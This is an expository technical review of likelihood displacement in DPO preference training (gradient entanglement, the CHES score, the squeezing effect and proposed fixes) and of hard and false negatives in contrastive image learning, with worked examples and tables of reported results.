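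Even spacing depends on bounded similarity. If embeddings could grow without limit, a network that already ranked every item correctly could keep lowering InfoNCE by making them longer, so no arrangement would be best. The same is true of DPO, because a log ratio has no upper bound and the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows. The theorem also requires the same classes to appear as negatives for many different anchors, whereas in DPO a rejected response belongs to one prompt.

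The isometric argument doesn't require embeddings to have unit length, but it needs all items to lie in one space with distances between them. The DPO loss contains no distance between responses to different prompts, so DPO has no direct counterpart to the cloud of points that shrinks in this argument.

Xuan and colleagues' version of entanglement depends on a shared anchor, because q is the product of two similarities to that anchor. The underlying cause, shared weights, is more general. When a model computes two scores with the same weights, an update meant to change one can also change the other. This can happen even if the vectors don't have unit length, the similarities are unbounded, or the loss has no anchor.

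## Why similar pairs can lower the probability of the chosen response

During DPO training, the chosen response often becomes less probable, even as its lead over the rejected response grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. The loss falls just as much when the chosen log-probability drops by 1 and the rejected one by 4 as when the chosen one rises by 2 and the rejected one drops by 1. Since a model's probabilities add up to one, any probability the two responses lose in total goes to responses that nobody has compared.

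### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues trace displacement to the weights that the two responses share. Write g₊ for the gradient of log π(chosen|x) and g₋ for the gradient of log π(rejected|x). One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by k(g₊ − g₋), where k is the learning rate times β times the pair weight. If the step is small, a log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this parameter change:

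change in log π(chosen|x) ≈ k( ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋ )
change in log π(rejected|x) ≈ k( g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖² )

Each line contains the other response's gradient, through the dot product g₊·g₋. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Suppose the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and their dot product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, in units of k. Both fall, while the margin between them grows by 3. Other values give other outcomes:

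| ‖g₊‖² | ‖g₋‖² | g₊·g₋ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The margin always changes by ‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative, so the loss improves in every row.

The probability of the chosen response falls only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds the ratio of their lengths, ‖g₊‖/‖g₋‖, so similar gradients alone are not enough. The second row meets this condition, with a cosine of 5/6 and a ratio of 2/3. If the gradients have equal length, as in the last row, the probability cannot fall. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, probably because rejected responses are often less probable and improbable tokens have larger gradients.

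The pair weight is part of k, so it scales both changes but cannot reverse either. The equations hold whether or not the label is correct, so correcting for flipped labels doesn't address displacement. Robust DPO should make displacement slightly worse because it raises every pair's weight.

### Shared endings

The dot product depends on where the two responses differ. Yuan and colleagues first consider single-token responses from a model that spreads its probability evenly over a few tokens, and they assume that training changes only the last layer. The dot product is then negative, so the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls.

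When the chosen and rejected responses share an ending, DPO can make that ending less probable. Suppose the prompt is a cheerful tweet, the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". DPO makes the word "sentiment" more probable after "Positive" and less probable after "Negative". These contexts are similar, so the update for each also affects the other. If the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward update has a strength of 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, and the downward update has a strength of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the two contexts share all their weights, the larger downward update makes "sentiment" less probable after both words. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for responses that differ in one token, assuming the shared ending is more probable after the chosen token. When the shared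 ending is longer, more tokens lose probability.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on pairs of similar responses. Training raised the probability of the chosen response only when it was the single word "Positive". The probability fell when "sentiment" was added, and fell further when "sentiment based on my judgement" was added. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the words shared by both responses were almost identical.

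### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with single-token responses. This doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the hidden states are frozen. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its current hidden state with a vector for that token, called the unembedding. When training can change the hidden state, DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose unembedding points that way.

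An invented example with one-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. Let the unembeddings be −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Someone prefers "No" to "Never", so the hidden state moves by −1 − (−2) = +1. The scores change by −1, −2 and +1, and subtracting their weighted average of −0.9 gives the changes in log-probability for a small step:

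| Token | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | −1 | −0.1 |
| "Never" (rejected) | −2 | −1.1 |
| "Yes" | +1 | +1.9 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the model moves towards "Yes". The update equations lead to the same result. The gradients with respect to the hidden state are −0.1 for "No" and −1.1 for "Never", so they point in the same direction, and the gradient for the rejected response is much larger in magnitude.

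Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models to give the chosen answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. These are some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
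| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" | none |

The researchers assigned the preferences themselves, so the labels were right by definition. Mislabelled pairs cannot explain this result, although they explain much of the damage from hard negatives in contrastive learning.

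The last row shows the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the model only changes how it writes "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, such as those with the opposite meaning.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that should predict displacement. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

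CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

This score is the chosen response's update equation with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the response's probability will fall. In the underlying theory, each pair of hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most coefficients were positive in practice, so Razin and colleagues set them all to one.

To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, took five subsets of 512 pairs from least to most similar, and trained a separate model on each. On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by CHES exactly matched their order by severity of displacement. The chosen responses gained probability in the least similar subset and lost a lot in the most similar one. They repeated the test with two other measures, edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other)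 and the dot product of the two final hidden states. Neither predicted the fall, and the chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset.

The failure of edit distance is surprising, given the experiment with shared endings. Edit distance may work only when the pairs follow a template. Both failed measures ignore the relative length of the gradients, which matters as much as their direction. CHES accounts for something like relative length by subtracting ‖H₊‖².

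Response length probably explains part of the score's success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested for harmful effects in a realistic task, training models to refuse unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked between the two.

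DPO on these pairs reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, which makes these pairs much like "No" and "Never". Training on such a pair can make the model more likely to comply even if the label is correct because one refusal is clearer than the other.

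When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. Adding supervised training on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. These pairs also have a larger quality gap, so this experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of quality. It also doesn't rule out that there was less damage because there was less training, although DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses caused no displacement.

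### The squeezing effect

Rejected responses that are very different from the chosen one can also cause displacement. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses the effect of training that pushes down a single token. With a step of size s, the token's score falls by s times one minus its probability. Every other token's score rises by s times its own probability, so the most probable of these other tokens gains the most.

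Here is the result for s = 1 with invented probabilities, once for an improbable rejected token and once for a probable one:

| Token | Before | After | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top choice | 0.899 | 0.954 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Chosen | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Another token | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

In the first case, the rejected token has almost no probability to lose, so the top choice's gain of 5.5 points comes almost entirely from the other two tokens, and the chosen token loses more than half its probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the top choice, meaning the most probable token other than the rejected one, always gains probability. They argue that the effect is strongest when the model is already confident and the rejected token is already improbable.

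These calculations leave out the pull on the chosen token. If both tokens follow exactly the same text, including the pull cancels the changes in all other scores, so the chosen token's score rises by s, the rejected token's falls by s, and the chosen token becomes more probable. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this, but expect squeezing to dominate when the two contexts are dissimilar, which they are after the responses diverge.

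Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit this account. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of those responses and many others. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less probable, while the total log-probability of the most probable token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest that this shift may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

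They also tried training the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so pushing them down should cause less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the usual one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

InfoNCE avoids this problem because it gives easy negatives almost no weight. But DPO starts every pair with a weight of 0.5, however improbable the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to the combination of an easy rejected response and a weight that doesn't shrink enough.

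*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why on-policy responses work better. Because the model sampled these responses, it probably gives them a high probability, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. But Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were also on-policy. Sampling from the model may reduce squeezing, but it doesn't stop two similar responses from interfering with each other.

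*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It attributes both to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes an optimizer that favours flatter regions. However, squeezing cannot fully explain displacement, because in the tests with "No" and "Never", the chosen token was the model's top choice before DPO, and squeezing should have made it more probable.

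### Comparison with a collapsing embedding

Xuan and colleagues showed in their work on entangled triplets that a triplet loss can fail in a related way. Like DPO, a triplet loss depends on the difference between two scores that the network computes with shared weights, so both scores can move in the same direction while the difference improves. In a hard triplet, the pull on a distant positive is stronger than the push on the negative, so both similarities rise. In DPO, by contrast, the push on the rejected response is often stronger than the pull on the chosen one, so both probabilities fall.

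Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the similarities stop rising once the embedding has collapsed. Displacement can continue for as long as training does, because the log-probability of the chosen response has no lower limit. A collapsed embedding is useless, but a model with severe displacement may still write good answers, because the probability lost by the chosen response goes to other responses.

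For the same reason, the fix for hard triplets is the opposite of the fixes for DPO. Xuan and colleagues remove the part of the loss that pulls the positive closer and keep the part that pushes the negative away. The same change to DPO would leave only the part that lowers the probability of the rejected response, which is when squeezing is worst. Fixes for DPO instead limit that part or strengthen the part that raises the probability of the chosen response.

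### Strengthening the pull

For the earlier gradients, with squared lengths 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, multiplying the pull on the chosen response by c changes the chosen log-probability by 4c − 5 and the rejected one by 5c − 9. The chosen log-probability rises if c is above 1.25, and the rejected one falls if c is below 1.8. Yuan and colleagues propose setting c to the length of the rejected gradient divided by that of the chosen gradient, here 1.5, which gives changes of +1 and −1.5. This choice raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one for any two gradients that don't point in exactly the same direction.

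A simpler method adds supervised training on the chosen response, with weight α. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that this term can easily dominate. With the common settings α = 1 and β = 0.1, c is 21 at the first step, so both responses in the example would become more probable. The term's weight also stays constant as the DPO weight shrinks. In their experiment on a small model, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose towards 100%, and the model moved far from the reference.

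DPOP, or DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, strengthens the pull only when necessary. It subtracts a penalty from the lead when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( u − λ · max(0, −r₊) )

Here r₊ is the chosen response's implicit reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. When r₊ is negative, DPOP pushes the chosen response's probability up 1 + λ times as strongly as DPO does, and when r₊ is positive, the two losses are the same. Cho and colleagues argue that DPOP can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without raising the chosen response's. In a toy problem with four responses per prompt, DPOP kept the chosen response's probability from falling but barely increased it, and some responses outside the dataset became more likely.

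### Limiting the push

Bounded-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix = λ · π(rejected|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected|x)

The mixture stays above (1 − λ) times the reference probability, however improbable the rejected response becomes. Once that response is improbable, pushing it down further barely reduces the loss. At λ = 0.5, the push on the rejected response, relative to the pull on the chosen one, starts at half of its strength in DPO. It falls to 9% of that strength once the rejected response has lost nine tenths of its probability.

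This also limits how far the chosen response can fall. If the loss never increases during training, the ratio of π(chosen|x) to π_mix is always at least what it was at the start, π_ref(chosen|x)/π_ref(rejected|x). Since π_mix is at least (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected|x), it follows that

π(chosen|x) ≥ (1 − λ) · π_ref(chosen|x)

For a dataset with one pair, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability at λ = 0.5. The proof doesn't extend to datasets with many pairs, because the total loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

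Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest every time, but each score comes from a single training run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance alone could shift a score by about two points.

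### Displacement-resistant losses

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) study DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model as a possible cause. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to an optimization problem in which this penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For a response whose probability is t times its reference value, the penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e (about 0.37) rather than at t = 1. If some response outside the dataset is at least as good, the optimal solution lowers both the chosen and the rejected response to at most about 37% of their reference probabilities.

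They call a penalty displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or higher. Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which changes the implicit reward from β log t to β(log t)/t. This makes a given lead much easier to reach, so the push fades much sooner. At β = 0.1, with the chosen response unchanged, SquaredPO reaches a lead of 2 when the rejected response's probability falls to 11% of its reference value, whereas under DPO that probability must fall by a factor of nearly 500 million.

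Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model. The chosen responses still lost probability, though less than with DPO. This is consistent with the theory because displacement resistance is necessary but not sufficient. The losses were also less persistent. With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability during the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% for SquaredPO.

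### Keeping the difficult pairs

Filtering removes pairs that might still be informative. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen et al.) introduces ComPO, which uses these pairs without following the DPO gradient. ComPO first runs DPO on the pairs whose two responses have clearly different log-probabilities under the reference model. For the remaining pairs, it makes small random changes to the output layer and checks which changes make the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable. It then combines the results into an update that aims directly for both effects, which entanglement can keep the DPO gradient from achieving.

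Leaving out the difficult pairs made little difference by itself. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.6% when trained with DPO on all pairs and 32.9% on the filtered pairs. ComPO raised it to 35.8%. With ComPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on this benchmark, from 24.1% with DPO to 26.2%, but its score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. These results are compatible with the filtering results of Razin and colleagues, because two responses can have similar log-probabilities but different hidden states. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs.

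Weakening the push also has a drawback. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, dispute that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland proved for a push on its own, explains a whole run of DPO. They took the responses that a model gives after training and measured, at earlier points in training, whether the pull and the push each moved the model towards them. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement came from the pull. On prompts from another dataset, the push moved the model away from the final responses early in training and towards them later. Removing the early push lowered the model's win rate, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the early push restrains the pull. They got better results than DPO by gradually shifting emphasis from the pull to the push, so the early push may need to be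 weaker but not absent.

### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be harmless. DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants despite it, and most requests have many good answers. If training makes the chosen response about boiling an egg less likely and an equally good one with different wording more likely, the user is no worse off.

Some displacement may be unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less probable. The argument holds if those responses are typical samples from the reference model. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Any change to the model's distribution therefore lowers the samples'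 average log-probability, even if the change improves the model. But real chosen responses often come from people or other models, and they gained probability in Razin and colleagues' subsets with the least similar pairs, so the fall is not always inevitable.

Ren and Sutherland's experiments are evidence against assuming that displacement is benign. Paraphrases of the chosen responses lost probability faster than the chosen responses did, but they should have gained some if the lost probability had gone to equally good answers. To tell harmless displacement from harmful, a developer has to check what the model writes in place of the chosen response, because the chosen response's probability fell to 3% or less both when Llama-3-8B switched from "Yes" to "yes" and when OLMo-1B switched from "No" to "Yes".

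## Image experiments that vary the hardness of negatives

A very hard negative can harm training because it is actually a match for the anchor, or because its gradient interferes with the positive's even though it is correctly labeled as a negative. Researchers can separate these two causes with image datasets such as ImageNet, which have human labels that contrastive training ignores. They can use the labels to find the negatives in the anchor's class and remove only those.

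In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) varied the hardness of the negatives used to train MoCo v2, an improved version of the queue-based method of He and colleagues. They trained the network for 200 passes over ImageNet. At every step, they ranked the negatives in the queue by their current similarity to the anchor and left some out of the loss. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output. When no negatives were left out, the classifier labeled about 67.5% of test images correctly.

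### Training on the hardest or the easiest negatives

| Negatives in the loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hardest 5% only | 66.7 |
| Next 5% only | 51.9 |
| Third 5% only | 19.5 |
| Easiest 95% | 62.1 |
| Easiest 90% | 57.0 |
| Easiest 85% | 47.9 |

Training with only the hardest 5% of negatives, about 3,300 of the 65,536 in MoCo's usual queue, came within about 0.7 points of the accuracy reached with all negatives. Using only the next 5% lowered accuracy by 15 points, and using only the third 5% lowered it by 47, with large differences between runs. Using only the easiest 95% lowered accuracy by about 5 points, although that group is 19 times as large as the hardest 5%. Leaving out only the second-hardest 5% did not lower accuracy.

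These figures probably understate how much a model can learn from the easier negatives. Cai and colleagues updated the ranking at every step, so when they trained on the second-hardest 5%, any negative that moved into the hardest 5% dropped out of the loss and was no longer pushed away from the anchor. Thousands of images could then crowd around each anchor. This crowding may explain the low accuracy as much as any lack of information in the remaining negatives.

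### Removing only the false negatives

The decisive experiment concerns the hardest 0.1%, or about 66 negatives per anchor. Cai and colleagues replaced whatever they removed with slightly older entries, so the number of negatives stayed the same. They trained three networks for each setting:

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at τ = 0.07 | Accuracy at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.78 | 67.48 |
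| Hardest 0.1% | 66.25 | 67.64 |
| Same-class items among the hardest 0.1% | 66.43 | 67.67 |
| Different-class items among the hardest 0.1% | 63.69 | 67.38 |
| Same-class items among the other 99.9% | 65.06 | 67.79 |
| All same-class items | 66.61 | 68.07 |

At a temperature of 0.07, removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Removing only those in the same class as the anchor produced the full gain, while removing only those from other classes lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The harm therefore came from false negatives, and the hardest true negatives were useful. False negatives whose embeddings were farther from the anchor's made little difference.

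*Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (Kalantidis, Sariyildiz et al., 2020) also removed all same-class negatives from MoCo v2, but on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy rose 3.8 points, from 78.0% to 81.8%, compared with 0.6 points at τ = 0.2 on the full dataset. False negatives are about ten times as common with 100 classes as with 1,000, which probably explains much of the difference.

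A negative pair counts as "false" here if both images share an ImageNet class. The final test measures classification into those same classes, so these gains might not carry over to tasks that need finer distinctions.

### The temperature trade-off

Raising the temperature from 0.07 to 0.2 gained 2.7 points, more than removing every same-class negative did. A higher temperature reduces the influence of the hardest negatives, including the false ones.

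Wang and Liu trained networks at many temperatures on four image datasets. Accuracy peaked at 0.2 or 0.3 and fell on either side. They explain this with two measurements:

uniformity = −log( average of exp(−t·d²) over pairs of images )
tolerance = average similarity of two images from the same class

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and t is a constant. Uniformity is higher when the embeddings are spread more evenly over the sphere. Low temperatures spread them out, which helps to separate the classes but also pushes similar images apart. High temperatures let similar images stay close but leave the whole embedding crowded. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. These are their results on 100 ImageNet classes, including a version of the loss that uses only the nearest 4,095 negatives:

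| | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary loss (%) | 71.5 | 75.1 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| Uniformity | 3.92 | 3.69 | 3.32 | 3.08 |
| Tolerance | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy, nearest negatives only (%) | 68.3 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Tolerance, nearest negatives only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

At a temperature of 1.0, restricting the loss to the nearest negatives added 10.7 points. A high temperature removes the emphasis on hard negatives, and this restriction restores it, so the exact temperature matters much less.

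The last two rows also weaken the explanation. With the restricted loss, tolerance was about a third of the ordinary loss's best-case value, yet accuracy was nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate variant had a tolerance of only 0.03. So low tolerance can't be harmful in itself. Accuracy probably depends more on whether images of the same class are closer to each other than to images of other classes, and Wang and Liu note that the restricted loss also lowers the similarity between classes.

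The removal experiments estimate the effect of false negatives more directly. Removing all same-class negatives shrinks the accuracy gap between temperatures 0.07 and 0.2 from 2.7 points to 1.5, so false negatives account for a little under half of the accuracy lost at the low temperature. Some of the rest may come from relying on too few negatives. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* replaces the fixed temperature with one that adapts to the model during training.

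### Why easy batches waste the positive

Even if most negatives are unnecessary, SimCLR needs large batches, partly because a larger batch is more likely to contain hard negatives. Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021) give another reason in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*. When a small batch contains only easy negatives, the factor 1 − P₊, which scales the whole InfoNCE gradient, is close to zero, so the network learns little even from a difficult positive.

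They remove the factor by leaving the positive out of the denominator:

loss = −s₊/τ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The negatives keep their relative weights, but their total weight is now always one. With batches of 256 images, this change raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.8% to 65.9%. With batches of 1,024, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 66.1%. So part of the benefit of large batches came from keeping the negatives' total weight high.

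The same change would be risky in DPO because it would remove the pair weight. The loss would then push equally hard on every pair, no matter how far ahead the chosen response already was.

### Finding and cancelling false negatives

Without labels, a method has to guess which negatives are false. In *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) make eight extra views of each anchor image and compare every negative with all of them. A picture of a dog's head may look unlike an anchor that shows only fur, but it should resemble another crop of the anchor image. The method scores each negative by its highest similarity to any extra view and treats the few highest-scoring negatives as false.

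They tried two ways of using these guesses. Elimination drops the suspected false negatives from the loss, and attraction treats them as additional positives. After 100 passes through ImageNet, SimCLR reached 66.4% accuracy, elimination 67.4% and attraction 68.2%. Eliminating as few as two of 8,190 negatives changed accuracy by up to one percentage point.

About 40% of the guesses were correct by the end of training, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Attraction depended much more than elimination on the quality of the guesses. When Huynh and colleagues made the guesses by comparing negatives only with the anchor, elimination still helped, but attraction did worse than SimCLR. This makes sense because eliminating a true negative by mistake removes only one of thousands, while attracting it trains the network to treat two unrelated images as a match.

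Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, find false negatives by clustering. After each pass through the data, they group all images by their embeddings and treat images in the same group as false negatives for each other. Early clusters are unreliable, so they start with only the most confident assignments and gradually accept the rest. Their ablation on CIFAR-100 shows that this schedule matters:

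| Use of the clusters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (SimCLR) | 71.5 |
| Elimination, all assignments from the start | 71.3 |
| Elimination, all assignments after pass 100 of 1,000 | 73.1 |
| Elimination, gradual acceptance | 74.0 |
| Attraction, gradual acceptance | 70.2 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, attraction did worse than doing nothing, the opposite of what Huynh and colleagues found. This is probably because Huynh's group attracted only the four most similar images, while Chen's group attracted whole clusters. With gradual elimination, clustering correctly flagged 43.3% of false negatives and wrongly flagged 0.35% of true negatives. Since true negatives are 99 times as common in CIFAR-100, only about 56% of the flagged images were false negatives. With attraction, the same calculation gives about 21%, perhaps because pulling wrongly grouped images together makes the next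 clustering worse.

In preference data, elimination corresponds to dropping a suspicious pair and attraction to reversing its label, which likewise needs more accurate guesses.

On ImageNet, gradual elimination reached 69.7%, compared with 67.5% for MoCo v2. Cai and colleagues reached 68.1% when they used the true labels to remove every same-class negative, so better negatives are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from the network between the encoder and the loss, which has three layers in Chen and colleagues' model and two in MoCo v2.

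Both groups may also overstate how much damage false negatives do. Huynh and colleagues gained 8.2 points over SimCLR when they used true labels, but their method then used other images of the same class as positives. Chen and colleagues found a gap between SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on ImageNet, and concluded that false negatives do more harm when there are more classes. But the supervised loss also pulls images of the same class together, so the gap includes the benefit of better positives. In separate studies by Cai and Kalantidis, removing false negatives without adding positives helped less with 1,000 classes than with 100.

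### Synthetic hard negatives

A queue contains few hard negatives late in training, so Kalantidis and colleagues make more. Their method, MoCHi, takes the negatives most similar to the anchor, mixes random pairs of their embeddings and rescales each mixture to length one. If two negatives each have similarity 0.7 to the anchor and 0.5 to each other, an equal mixture has similarity 0.81, because averaging shortens the vector and rescaling it increases its dot product with the anchor. MoCHi can also mix a negative with the anchor, always giving the negative the larger share. Neither kind of mixing requires running new images through the network.

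On 100 ImageNet classes, MoCHi raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.0%. It still added 0.7 points with same-class negatives removed, so the gain doesn't depend on false negatives. On the full ImageNet, it didn't reliably improve classification. But when Kalantidis and colleagues fine-tuned the network to locate objects in photographs, MoCHi raised average precision from 53.7 to 54.7 after 100 passes of pre-training and from 56.8 to 57.5 after 200.

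Dong, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Hard Negative Samples for Contrastive Learning*, combined mixing with the hardness-weighted loss of Robinson and colleagues. Their ablation shows which part did the work:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.4 | 52.0 | 25.2 |
| With synthetic negatives | 82.6 | 51.9 | 25.3 |
| With hardness weighting | 85.9 | 58.7 | 37.2 |
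| With both | 86.2 | 60.0 | 37.3 |

Synthetic negatives alone had almost no effect. The weighting helped a lot, but all these runs used a temperature of 0.5, and InfoNCE gives hard negatives little emphasis at that temperature. The weights roughly double that emphasis, as a temperature of 0.25 would, so lowering the temperature might have produced part of the gain.

*SynCo* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) synthesizes negatives in six ways, including adding noise and taking small steps that raise their similarity to the anchor. After 200 passes through ImageNet, SynCo reached 67.9% accuracy, 0.4 points above MoCo v2. After 800 passes it was 0.4 points behind, but in a single run where synthesis stopped at pass 400, it led by 0.5 points. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki suggest that synthetic negatives eventually make the task too hard.

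Their ablations raise doubts about whether hardness is responsible for even these gains. One of the six ways starts from a hard negative and moves it away from the anchor, which makes it easier. By their formula, a negative with similarity 0.7 ends up at about 0.27 or lower. Yet this method improved accuracy by 0.5 points, as much as any other single method. The size of the queue mattered more. In the same tests, plain MoCo v2 with a queue of about 8,000 scored 50.5%, better than SynCo at any queue size. (These scores are far below the 78.0% that Kalantidis and colleagues got with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, so the runs were probably short.)

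### Image and image-text training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the work on images alone has since moved away from negatives. In the DINO family of methods, whose third version appeared in 2025, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for another view of the same image. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki list 75.3% for the first DINO after 800 passes, compared with 71.6% for their own best run, though DINO also uses extra crops of each image. Some researchers still work on negatives, and *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) looks for false ones across the dataset during training.

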